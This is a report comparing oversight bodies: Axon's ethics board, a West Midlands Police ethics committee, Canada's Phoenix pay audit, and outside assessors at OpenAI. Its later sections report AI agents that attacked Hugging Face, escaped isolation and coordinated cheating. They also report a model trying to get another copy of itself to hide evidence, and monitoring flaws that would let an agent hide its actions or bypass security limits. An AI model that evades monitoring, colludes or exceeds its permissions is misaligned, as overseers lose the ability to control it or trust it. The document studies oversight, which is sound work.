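Employees face similar pressure. Those other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, but most have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and a halted release before then could cost them a great deal. OpenAI's staff were in the middle of a share sale when their board dismissed Altman. Anthropic's trustees hold no shares, so a fall in the price would not hurt them, but it might hurt the four directors they elect, who would have to cast the votes.

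## Advisory boards at Axon and West Midlands Police

Anthropic's trustees can replace the directors they elect if those directors ignore them, but two older bodies, one at Axon and one at West Midlands Police, could only give advice. Axon sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces. West Midlands Police covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, and develops some of its own software for predicting crime. Axon's board published occasional reports but did most of its work in private, until nine members resigned in protest. The police committee routinely publishes its papers, minutes and advice.

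### Face recognition on body cameras

Axon set up its ethics board in April 2018. Government Technology's *Axon Decides Against Facial Recognition for Body Cameras* describes it as a panel of 11 experts in fields that included AI, privacy, law enforcement and civil liberties. The Policing Project, a group at New York University School of Law, staffed the board and organised its meetings and publications. The project's founder, Barry Friedman, was a member of the board and later its chair. The board therefore had staff from outside the company, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is not known to have.

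The board's first report dealt with face recognition. A body camera with face matching would compare the faces of people an officer meets with a database of photographs, and could alert the officer if one of them was wanted. Face detection is a simpler technique that finds faces in an image without identifying anyone.

After a year of meetings and research, Axon's AI Ethics Board concluded that face recognition was too unreliable for body cameras and performed unequally across races and genders. A false match could lead an armed officer to stop an innocent person. The board asked Axon to commit not to develop face-matching products, and Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*.

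Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, worded his promise more narrowly. He said the company would not be "commercializing" face matching on its body cameras "at this time", as quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*. This left Axon free to research the technology and to change its mind later. The board had not ruled out face recognition on body cameras either, and had only begun to discuss whether it could ever be justified, according to the Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*.

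Axon took the advice, which was probably easy to accept. Smith said that the technology had limitations on body cameras, so Axon was giving up a product that might not have worked well. The members later credited the board with other changes, including Axon's withdrawal of a new tool for collecting data from social media, but admitted that Axon had sometimes rejected their advice.

### The Taser-armed drone

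In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a plan to put Tasers on drones and other robots. The board considered the plan for more than a year. Axon proposed a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might keep an officer from having to fire a gun. The argument for the pilot was that it might save the life of someone whom police would otherwise have shot.

In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Even after considering the safeguards Axon had offered, the majority worried that an armed drone might lead police to use force more often, and that police would use it most against Black people and other marginalised groups. A research review commissioned by the board had found mixed evidence on whether Tasers increase the use of force, according to the Policing Project's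 *Project ION Key Takeaways*.

The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible pilot program would need. They had just begun to write a public report when gunmen killed shoppers in Buffalo and schoolchildren in Uvalde.

On June 2 Axon announced a much larger plan to stop mass shootings with Taser-armed drones. It would station the drones in schools and other public places and surround those places with cameras streaming live video. The board had never considered this use of the drones, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). The board had also warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance.

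Friedman learned of the announcement in advance. He told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to make it without consulting the board, a step Axon's agreed procedures required. Smith went ahead, and four days later Friedman and eight others resigned. They wrote in their statement that they had always understood their role to be advisory but had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner.

The board had 13 members by then, according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), so one apparently did not vote on the pilot. Nine members resigned but only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one person who had not opposed the smaller plan left over the larger one. That person probably objected to how Axon treated the board as well as to the drone itself.

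Within a week of the announcement, Axon paused the project and said it had meant the announcement to start a conversation. Public protest had also put pressure on the company. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thanked both the people who had complained on social media and the board members who had resigned. EFF (2022) disclosed that one of its own lawyers was among those who resigned. The resignations and the protest came within days of each other, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed to the pause.

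### Axon after the resignations

Axon could resume a paused project at any time, and the nine members who had resigned no longer received its plans. In January 2023 they published a report on their concerns, according to the Policing Project's *Report on Axon Enterprise's Proposal* (2023). By September Axon had bought a company that makes military drones. It was still interested in the drone business, though the purchase doesn't prove that it had gone back to the Taser drone.

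Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that match faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people. Friedman told the Associated Press he was concerned that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting. Smith described the trial as early field research and said Axon was not launching a product.

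Smith's answer is consistent with his 2019 promise, which ruled out only selling face matching, and only for the time being. It is harder to reconcile with the board's request, which covered development. Axon could argue that only testing can show whether the technology has become reliable. But Friedman was asking who had examined the plan before officers wore the cameras, and in 2019 he and his colleagues had spent a year on that question.

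### A tool to predict serious violence

West Midlands Police led the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), a project that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, funded on behalf of several police forces. The NDAS team brought its tools to the force's ethics committee for advice. The office of the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force, provided the committee's secretariat.

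In November 2019 the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS) presented a tool called Most Serious Violence. It was supposed to predict which people already known to the police would commit their first serious offence with a gun or knife in the next 24 months. NDAS's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) described the tool as "nearly ready for operationalisation".

The tool turned each person's police records into a set of numbers. These included counts of past offences, times the person had been a victim, and appearances in intelligence reports. They also included scores for how closely written notes about the person resembled language about guns and knives, and how closely the person was linked through contacts to people charged with serious violence. NDAS then used a random forest, which combines the results of many simple decision trees, to give each person a risk score. It left out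 ethnicity, gender and location to reduce bias, but this could not remove any bias in the records. For example, if officers watch one group more closely, its members will appear in more intelligence reports.

NDAS trained the tool on records from before 2014 and tested it on records from 2015 and 2016. Its main measure was precision, the share of people marked as high-risk who went on to commit the offence:

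precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

The National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS) reported a precision of 54% for the West Midlands and 74% for West Yorkshire. At 54% precision, 54 of every 100 people the tool picked out would be correct identifications. *NDAS An overview* (2019) gave a single figure of 73% on an overview slide, which was close to the West Yorkshire result but 19 percentage points above the result for the West Midlands, the force that the committee advised.

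NDAS argued that mistakes would have "minimal impact" on people's rights because officers would still make the decisions. It also reported no significant problems with the data. A reviewer from the company helping to build the tool had checked the method and recommended some changes, but NDAS was still looking for an outside organisation to evaluate it.

The committee had ties to the project it was reviewing. Its chair, the legal scholar Marion Oswald, belonged to a group that helped govern NDAS, and the commissioner's office oversaw the project's funding. These ties may have given the committee better information, but they also meant that Oswald had to judge a project she had some part in governing. NDAS listed the "existing system of oversight, challenge, and review" among its reasons for putting the tool into use. An organisation can cite review by an advisory body as a reason to use a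 tool that the body has not approved.

### The coding error

By March 2020, NDAS had found coding errors that made the tool unusable. The public record suggests that the project team found them. One committee member praised the team for "having evaluated its own work", according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020), which sets out members' comments beside NDAS's replies. The members had read summaries of the tool and its results, which were very unlikely to reveal a programming mistake.

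Wired reported in August 2020 that the tool's precision fell below 20% for both forces once NDAS had corrected the error. More than 80 of every 100 people it marked as high-risk would have been marked wrongly. If the team had not rechecked its work, police might have started using scores they believed were right more than half the time.

The same committee member warned that an inaccurate tool could lead to sanctions against people the police had no reasonable basis to suspect. NDAS agreed that it had to evaluate its tools thoroughly before using them. It also said it would have made every effort to avoid coercive measures based only on a prediction.

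Another member asked why NDAS had started work on new versions before explaining why the first had failed. Police records may not contain the information needed to predict violence, in which case even a correctly programmed tool would fail. The committee asked NDAS to look into this possibility before returning with a new proposal.

Members also had trouble getting clear figures. A separate NDAS tool searched police records for signs of modern slavery. NDAS reported that the tool's recall, the share of real cases it found, was 60.6%. One member took this to mean that the tool would miss a considerable number of cases. NDAS replied that it missed only 17.02%, which may have been a share of some other total. But by NDAS's own definition of recall, the tool missed 39.4%, so the member was right. The committee asked NDAS to use whole numbers in future and to state how many people it expected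 a tool to identify, how many of those would be mistakes, and how many cases the tool would miss.

### The vote to reject the tool

NDAS came back in July 2020 with a different design. The tool would list the 100 people it ranked as most likely to commit serious violence, and officers would need their own justification before acting on a name. Nick Dale, the NDAS superintendent, said early results suggested that a version for under-25s was more precise than the force's existing method of choosing people.

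This argument is serious because police already decide whom to watch, and a tool that is often wrong could still be an improvement if officers are wrong more often without it. The members advised against the tool partly because NDAS had not given them enough information to judge whether it improved on current decisions. They did not reject the argument in principle.

One member thought accuracy for individuals was "clearly very low". Another complained that the committee had raised the same concerns from the beginning and that NDAS seemed to be pushing the project forward "no matter what". Several others agreed. Dale assured them that the tool would not go ahead without the committee considering it.

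The committee then voted unanimously to advise rejection, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020). Besides the missing comparison, the committee wanted to know why NDAS considered the tool's accuracy sufficient and how police would avoid harming the young people the tool identified. It had asked about these points more than once without getting clear enough answers.

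The committee advised on seven projects that day and voted against only the violence tool. It supported the modern slavery tool with minor changes and two other projects with major ones, and asked for more information about the remaining three. It also praised the force's analysts for dropping a project after they found that reports of tension in a community could not predict violence there.

NDAS does not appear to have deployed the violence tool. In November 2021 it brought the committee a separate project on violent crime that involved no predictive modelling, and explained that this differed from the "previously presented" attempt to identify likely offenders (National Data Analytics Solution, 2022).

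### The committee since 2020

The committee continued to question predictions about individuals. In 2023 it asked for more information about a tool that estimated the future risk from stalkers, because members doubted its accuracy (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2023).

The committee also followed up on older projects. Members had worried that senior officers might not understand the limitations of a tool for mapping violent crime. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024), the committee heard in March 2024 that the responsible chief superintendent had been briefed and understood the limitations. The force had also sent a new communications plan to the teams concerned. This is useful evidence of checking, but the committee relied on what it was told and did not test the officer's understanding.

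Oswald was still chair in June 2024. The commissioner's website now lists a "Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel", which appears to be the same body under a new name.

The force's most damaging known problem with AI involved Microsoft's Copilot, a generative AI assistant used as an ordinary office tool. In October 2025 the force advised local officials on the risks of a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv, and the officials barred the Israeli club's supporters. The police material referred to an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told members of Parliament in January 2026 that the mistake came from Copilot. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined the force's conduct in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, and both the inspectorate and a parliamentary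 committee raised concerns about the force's use of AI tools.

It is unclear whether the ethics panel knew that officers were using Copilot for this kind of work. The panel has mainly reviewed projects that analysts write up and bring to a meeting. An officer who asks a general assistant a question has no project to submit, so the panel could carefully review every predictive tool and still not learn about this use. To find out, the panel would have needed to ask the force for a list of all the AI tools its staff used.

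### The five-step test

The table applies the test to the two main cases. In both, the known problem was that a proposed product was dangerous, although NDAS also had a technical defect.

| Step | Axon's armed drone | NDAS's violence tool |
|---|---|---|
| Learned of the problem | Axon told the board about the pilot in 2021, but gave it no proper chance to consider the plan for schools | The project team reported its own coding error |
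| Understood it | Yes, after more than a year of study | Mostly, though members lacked information about accuracy and use |
| Had the power to act | No, only to advise | No, only to advise |
| Used what power it had | It voted against the pilot, objected to the announcement, and lost nine members in protest | It asked for more information in March 2020 and advised rejection in July |
| Checked the result | Former members published a report in 2023 without access to Axon's later plans | NDAS returned in 2021 with a different project |

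Both bodies did fairly well at the first step because the developer brought the matter to them. Before the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, OpenAI's staff dealt with the warnings themselves, and there is no sign that they told the company's oversight committee. Nothing suggests that either advisory board could inspect a developer's systems without permission, so an organisation might well be able to hide a coding error from such a board. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how an advisory board would handle a defect that managers wanted to conceal.

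In its first report, the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board (2019) warned against unnecessarily limiting the scope of its input. Three years later, Axon announced something other than the limited pilot on which the board had formed a detailed opinion.

### Resignation and published minutes as pressure

An advisory body has to make it risky to ignore its advice. The West Midlands committee did this by publishing its advice, usually within about two months of a meeting. Anyone could read that the committee had voted unanimously against the violence tool, and why. If the force had used the tool anyway and it had wrongly singled out a teenager, the family's lawyer could have cited the committee's warning.

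Publication also makes it harder to avoid a question. When NDAS replied to members in a public document, readers could see which points it had answered and which it had passed over. One member wrote that any ethical framework for police technology needed "teeth", meaning a commitment to respond openly to recommendations, and thought the commissioner and chief constable had already made that commitment in the West Midlands. This gives a board less power than a veto would, but the organisation has to come up with a reason for rejecting advice and publish it.

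Some information cannot go into public papers. NDAS offered to show the committee examples of modern slavery cases but said the examples would not be suitable for publication. Officers might also be less frank if they expect reporters to read the minutes. The force's analysts showed little sign of this in July 2020, when they openly described a project that had failed.

Axon's board members had a more dramatic way to apply pressure, which was to resign. Friedman's private appeal to Smith did not stop the announcement, but Axon paused the drone soon after the members and the public objected openly. The board had little influence left afterwards, because members who resign lose access to the company's plans and cannot resign again. Members also cannot easily resign over every rejected recommendation, so they have to put up with smaller disagreements and save the threat for serious ones. A company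 may learn roughly how much they will tolerate.

Resignation also works better when outsiders can understand the dispute. Most people can picture an armed drone in a school and form an opinion about it. An adviser who resigned over a gap in an AI developer's monitoring software would have more to explain, and might have to explain it without revealing confidential information.

Published advice seems the better routine method, since members can use it at every meeting without giving up their seats. But the West Midlands case is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because NDAS might have abandoned the violence tool without any advice. By July 2020 the tool had already lost most of its claimed accuracy. At Axon, Smith had just publicly committed the company to the drone, so a pause was embarrassing for him. The board members who resigned may therefore have faced much more resistance than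 the West Midlands committee did.

The two organisations also differ too much to compare directly, since Axon is a company with customers and shareholders and West Midlands Police is a public body under an elected commissioner. A better test of published advice would be a case where the committee unanimously opposed a tool that worked and that the police badly wanted. Face recognition at Axon comes closest. The company followed the board's published advice while the technology was unreliable, but the board that had given it no longer existed when Axon decided to try face matching in Edmonton.

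## The audit of Canada's Phoenix pay system

Phoenix, the payroll system of Canada's federal government, was not an AI project, but it is a useful comparison because the official record is unusually full. Government auditors read the executives' emails and worked out what the executives knew on the day of the launch. Outsiders mostly cannot tell who at OpenAI or Anthropic had heard of a problem before the company made a decision.

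The main source is the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). The project began in 2009 to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. Public Services and Procurement Canada, which runs the payroll, hired IBM to adapt a commercial program and moved the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The government expected to save about 70 million Canadian dollars a year, mostly by replacing 1,200 pay advisor positions with 550 jobs at Miramichi.

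Three executives ran the project. Above them was the deputy minister, who despite the title is a department's most senior civil servant.

### How the auditors worked

The Auditor General reports to Parliament, not to the departments he audits. His office carried out a performance audit of Phoenix. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) explains that in this type of audit, auditors set criteria, gather evidence on whether they are met, report both good and bad findings, and reach a conclusion. They do not comment on the merits of a policy. The Phoenix auditors therefore examined how the department had managed the project, not whether centralising the payroll had been wise.

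On governance, the auditors asked whether oversight bodies were in place and worked, whether the deputy minister received independent advice, and whether the decision to launch was reasonable and based on complete and accurate information.

To answer them, the auditors analysed the emails of ten senior executives, including the three in charge, from April 2008 to April 2016. They interviewed officials in nine departments and agencies and checked a sample of the functions that Phoenix was supposed to have at launch. The department had produced "dashboards" rating other departments as ready for Phoenix but could not explain how it had calculated some of the ratings, so the auditors also read the checklists that those departments had sent in.

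The auditors took their standard largely from the government's own rules. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that approves spending, requires deputy ministers to ensure that projects have effective oversight and expects them to receive independent assurance from their internal auditors. Guidance from its staff, the Treasury Board Secretariat, recommends an independent review between the end of development and launch. Using these rules made it harder for the department to complain that the auditors had invented a standard afterwards.

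The auditors judged the launch on the information available at the time. This matters because warnings look clearer once the outcome is known, and by 2018 everyone knew that Phoenix had failed.

### How the defects built up

In spring 2012, IBM told the department that Phoenix would cost $274 million, but the Treasury Board had approved $155 million. The department did not consider asking for more money, and the executives worked with IBM to shrink the project to fit the budget. They removed or deferred more than 100 important functions, decided not to test some others, assigned fewer staff, and cut the gap between the two launch dates from seven months to two. They did not check whether a much smaller system could still deliver the promised savings.

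One deferred function was processing retroactive pay, which is money owed for work already done. For example, an employee who filled in for her manager may be owed a higher rate for those weeks.

The department had listed 984 functions that pay advisors would need. The auditors reviewed 111 and found that 30 were missing at launch. Of the other 81, 20% had failed the department's tests, and nobody had retested the ones that failed. The failure rate among all 984 may have been different, but the department could not have known it because it never tested Phoenix as a whole system.

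A pilot in one department would have shown how Phoenix behaved in real use while the old system still paid everyone. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects in critical functions. Rescheduling it would have delayed the launch, so they decided to launch Phoenix in all departments without a pilot.

Advisors at the new pay centre in Miramichi were also handling fewer files than planned. Before the changes, a pay advisor handled 184 employees' files on average. The department expected this to rise to 200 after the move to Miramichi and to 400 with Phoenix. By July 2015, it knew that the Miramichi advisors were handling about 150 each, but the executives neither hired more advisors nor lowered the target.

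### Who received the warnings

The table follows the most important warnings from July 2015 to the launch on February 24, 2016.

| Warning | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015: Miramichi advisors can handle 23,000 fewer files than the centre already holds | The department, including the executives | The executives kept the plan to double the advisors' workload |
| January 2016: departments' checklists show hundreds of employees at risk of wrong pay or none | The department | Its February dashboards rated departments as ready |
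| January 27: the consultancy S.i. Systems raises concerns about contingency plans, upgrades and security | The executives | The same review concluded that Phoenix was ready |
| Late January: 14 departments and agencies report problems with training, testing and the pay centre | The department | On January 29 its representatives told more than 30 deputy and associate deputy ministers that the problems were solved or in hand |
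| February 11: the consultancy Gartner calls it a critical risk that Phoenix might not pay people accurately and on time | The Treasury Board Secretariat, which sent the report to the department | The executives did not consider it before the launch |
| Before launch: a summary of test results lists major defects still unresolved | The executives | They went ahead |

On February 18 the executives told their deputy minister that everything was ready. The briefing documents mentioned none of the significant problems the executives knew about.

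The project's formal documents made the executives responsible for deciding to launch. The deputy minister was responsible for overseeing the project and could presumably have overruled them. The Treasury Board could have reconsidered the plan in 2012 if the department had gone back to it and disclosed what it was cutting. The heads of the other departments were legally required to pay their staff correctly but had no role in the decision to launch. They heard about it on January 29 at an advisory forum that had no formal power to challenge what it was told.

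The auditors counted eight "oversight" committees and three executive committees on the project. Ten of the eleven were chaired by one of the three executives or by someone who reported to them. The other, an external advisory committee, advised the deputy minister through the executives. The auditors called this "just a project management structure", though the department regarded it as oversight.

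Two other possible sources of independent advice also failed. The department's files showed that it had planned four internal audits of Phoenix, and its internal auditors carried out none. S.i. Systems was an outside firm, but the executives helped write its interview questions and approved its list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project.

Gartner's assessment was the most independent because the Treasury Board Secretariat had commissioned it in response to departments' worries. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay needs and running the old system alongside the new one. But it arrived 13 days before the launch, and its findings never reached the deputy minister. The secretariat could have sent him the report directly.

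It is less certain that an informed deputy minister would have stopped the launch. IBM's Beth Bell told a Senate committee that the executives felt the system had to be fully live by April because pay advisors "had already been given their notices", according to the Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Report 1, Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). The department also warned that it lacked the money and the advisors to keep the old system running. By February 2016 a delay would have been expensive, partly because of the department's earlier decisions. He might have chosen Gartner's gradual launch, but he would have had far better options in June 2015, when the executives cancelled the pilot.

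The auditors concluded that the executives knew about serious defects but did not understand the importance of the warnings. They did not accuse the executives of wanting Phoenix to fail. The emails and briefing papers are strong evidence of what the executives knew and left out, but much weaker evidence of why. Nobody had written down the decision to launch, so there was no record of why the executives accepted the risks. Experiments on ignored warnings, discussed later, suggest some possible reasons.

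### The damage and the replacement

The department took four months to recognise serious pay problems, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems*. About 51% of employees had an error in their pay of April 19, 2017. By that summer, more than 150,000 people paid through the Miramichi centre had unresolved pay problems, as Canadian HR Reporter's *Phoenix issues will cost millions to fix* reported, and errors across the government totalled over $520 million.

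By November 2017, the government had set aside $540 million for repairs, but the Auditor General warned that month that the real cost would be much higher, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Auditor General's Opening Statement* (2017). By March 2026, Phoenix had cost taxpayers about $5 billion, according to CityNews' *Public servant 'scared' to retire due to problems with Phoenix pay system* (2026). The public servant in the headline, Jennifer MacDougall, had just received a demand for about $10,500 because of an error in her pay file dating from between 2014 and 2018.

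The department and the secretariat agreed to all five of the auditors' recommendations. They promised independent reviews at key decisions, oversight that included the heads of other departments, and internal audits with results reported to the deputy minister. Members of Parliament on the Standing Committee on Public Accounts also asked for a clear definition of "independent review" and a guarantee that the department would apply internal auditors' findings before a launch. They were "appalled and angry" that the three executives had lost only one year's performance pay.

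The committee also blamed the executives for the four missing internal audits, whereas the Auditor General's staff had attributed that failure to the internal audit function. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Internal auditors need protection from project managers if the managers blocked the audits, but somebody has to check on the auditors if they never pressed for the work.

A new system called Dayforce is due to replace Phoenix. According to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*, the department was finishing Dayforce's design and build in August 2026, and the first three organisations should start using it in 2027. The preliminary cost estimate is $4.2 billion, excluding what other departments will spend on the move. At the end of September 2025, Phoenix still had a backlog of over 233,000 pay transactions affecting more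 than 133,000 employees. The backlog had fallen to 216,000 transactions by late February 2026, and in May the department's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) pointed to "recent positive changes to address the backlog".

In their 2026 report, the auditors concluded that the department and the secretariat were managing the new project in a way that could deliver accurate pay and value for money. But they also found a familiar risk that the project could have less time for testing, because in January 2026 the department had cut about three years from the schedule, partly to avoid the cost of running two systems side by side.

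### A procedure for auditing a decision

The Phoenix audit suggests four steps for examining any decision to go ahead with a risky system, including an AI model. The example below applies them to Phoenix's missing retroactive pay function.

1. List the defects that people knew about on the date of the decision. By February 24, 2016, the executives knew that Phoenix could not process retroactive pay, because they had deferred the function themselves. They planned to add it only after all 101 departments and agencies had switched.
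2. Trace each defect to the person who could stop the work. The executives had both the knowledge and the authority to launch. The trail ends with them, because they did not tell the deputy minister, and the department had not told the Treasury Board that it was removing or deferring functions.
3. Compare the evidence that managers held with the evidence they showed. They held the record of what they had cut and a summary of failed tests. On January 29 other departments' leaders heard of more than 100 outstanding defects, with manual solutions for them. That list may not have included retroactive pay, since a function that nobody has built can easily be left off a list of faults. The deputy minister's briefing documents on February 18 mentioned no significant problem at all.
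4. Check whether managers carried out earlier recommendations. Gartner had advised running both systems in parallel. A comparison of the two payrolls would probably have exposed the missing payments, but the executives launched without one.

The fourth step can be repeated years later. The secretariat and unions agreed in 2018 on simpler rules for retroactive pay, but by September 2025 they had not agreed on simpler rules for employees who temporarily fill a higher post, one of the most common reasons for owing retroactive pay. Auditor General Karen Hogan called the lack of progress on simplification "concerning" a decade after Phoenix's launch, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government's new pay system* (2026). Her auditors did not examine how the department was testing Dayforce, so their favourable conclusion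 does not show that the department has corrected the testing failures of 2016.

An auditor could apply the same procedure to OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests on July 7, 2026. The list of known defects would start with the message board that responders had identified on June 27. The auditor would then need the name of whoever approved the restart, the documents that person saw, and any earlier advice about isolating the agents. OpenAI has published none of these, but they probably exist in emails, chat logs or incident tickets. Members of the Safety and Security Committee could ask for them without needing to understand how the agents escaped.

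### What does not carry over

The Auditor General works under an act of Parliament and publishes his findings even if the department objects. An assessor at an AI developer usually has only the access that a contract provides, although some laws now require audits, as the next section explains. Without the emails, the Phoenix auditors would have found it much harder to establish what the executives knew.

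Phoenix was also easier to audit than an AI model. Everyone agrees that a payroll system should pay people the right amount, and auditors can measure errors in dollars. Experts may disagree about whether a model's behaviour in a test is a defect, and the danger may be something the model has not yet done. The government's project rules existed before Phoenix, while AI developers write their own safety frameworks and can change them. An auditor might find that a developer had followed every rule and still not know whether the model was safe.

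Another difference is that the department had no competitors, so its executives could not argue that delaying Phoenix would let a less careful rival get ahead. An AI developer can make that argument, and an auditor who examines only the company's records has little basis for judging it.

Finally, the Auditor General reported on the launch more than two years later. That was soon enough to inform the replacement of a system meant to last for decades. An AI developer may retire a model that soon after launch, so its auditors would have to examine its decisions within weeks, or before they take effect.

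## Outside assessors and audits required by law

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI twice let outside researchers examine its internal records, and in November it signed agreements for longer visits. Unlike the Phoenix auditors, these researchers worked on terms they had negotiated with the company.

Outside assessors could narrow the information gap, because a committee that hears from them no longer depends entirely on managers. Assessors can find and publish problems, but they have no power over the work they examine, so someone else must stop it.

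### The summer investigations at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research studied the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on site, from July 29 to 31. It invited them back for August 5 and 6 after they asked how it had assembled their data. They returned on August 15 and 16 for a fuller set of records because they had pointed out gaps in the earlier one. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited reasoning, and from a copy of the agents' message board.

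The extra visits corrected at least one misunderstanding that two days would not have been enough to clear up. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the messages, and the researchers took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the cheating.

More access also produced more material than three people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. An assessor with access to all of the company's records would have the same problem on a larger scale.

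METR took no payment for the investigation but used about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose which dates the researchers could study and could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the terms. Their private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They were able to state publicly that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

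METR also admitted that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies. The researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their substantive claims. The admission shows that refusing payment does not make an assessor fully independent if the company can decline to invite it again.

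One researcher from METR and one from Redwood separately reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system from July 21 to August 11. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

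They found a flaw that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to bypass security restrictions and act with the user's full permissions. An oversight committee needs to hear about such flaws, since managers might otherwise assure it in good faith that the company monitors its agents.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. This time the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had responded to the review by patching every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, which is the last step of the five-step test. It is unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee saw the full report.

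### The limits of testing a finished model

OpenAI had already used outside testing. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence for, the company's claims about dangerous abilities and safeguards. Until recently, though, developers often gave outside evaluators only the final version of a model, shortly before its release.

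Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late. A model can do serious harm while employees are using it internally, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alert. An evaluator with access only to the model cannot examine either. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

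In June, shortly before the breach, METR (2026) made a related argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving during internal use, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If a later model misbehaved much less, training could have worked, or the model could have learned to avoid the monitoring. METR thought ordinary tests before release could not show which had happened, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

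This argument is strong, and the Hugging Face breach supports it. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a test of the finished product would not have covered that model.

### The September pledges

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, calling it "employee-like access". Neither phrase is exact, since employees' access varies with their jobs, but most employees can read their company's internal messages and talk to colleagues without asking permission.

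OpenAI set out its own priorities ten days later, naming four areas that it wanted outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that the company should have time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. This is normal practice for software flaws, where early publication can help an attacker. Until publication, however, only the assessor and the company know about the problem, so no outside pressure can push managers to act. It therefore matters a great deal whether the assessor also tells the oversight committee.

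In October METR published a proposal for assessing unreleased models. It wrote that evaluators would ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including to training code. This standard is more useful than Altman's because it ties access to the question under study. Reuters reported the same month that AI companies worried that evaluators working inside one company might take its secrets to a rival.

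Anthropic's progress on its pledge is harder to follow than OpenAI's. In mid-November, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, reported only that Anthropic had said it would set up such a program, and named no assessors or terms. Anthropic deserves credit for making the commitment first. But assessors get no access until the company agrees on what they may see and publish, and OpenAI's experience suggests that these negotiations can considerably narrow a broad promise.

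### The agreements of November 16

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive or work against the people who control them. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. METR looks for dangerous behaviour, and Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems.

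| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls? | What is happening inside models during training, and how can OpenAI correct it? | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Are OpenAI's alignment tests after training good enough? |
| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
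| Systems and records | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant code and data, monitoring systems | Internal models and systems, through Goodfire's own software | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents |
| Staff | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo may suggest names | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; limits unclear | Unclear | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
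| Publication | Two reports, subject to redaction | Findings as the work progresses | Findings, subject to redaction | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
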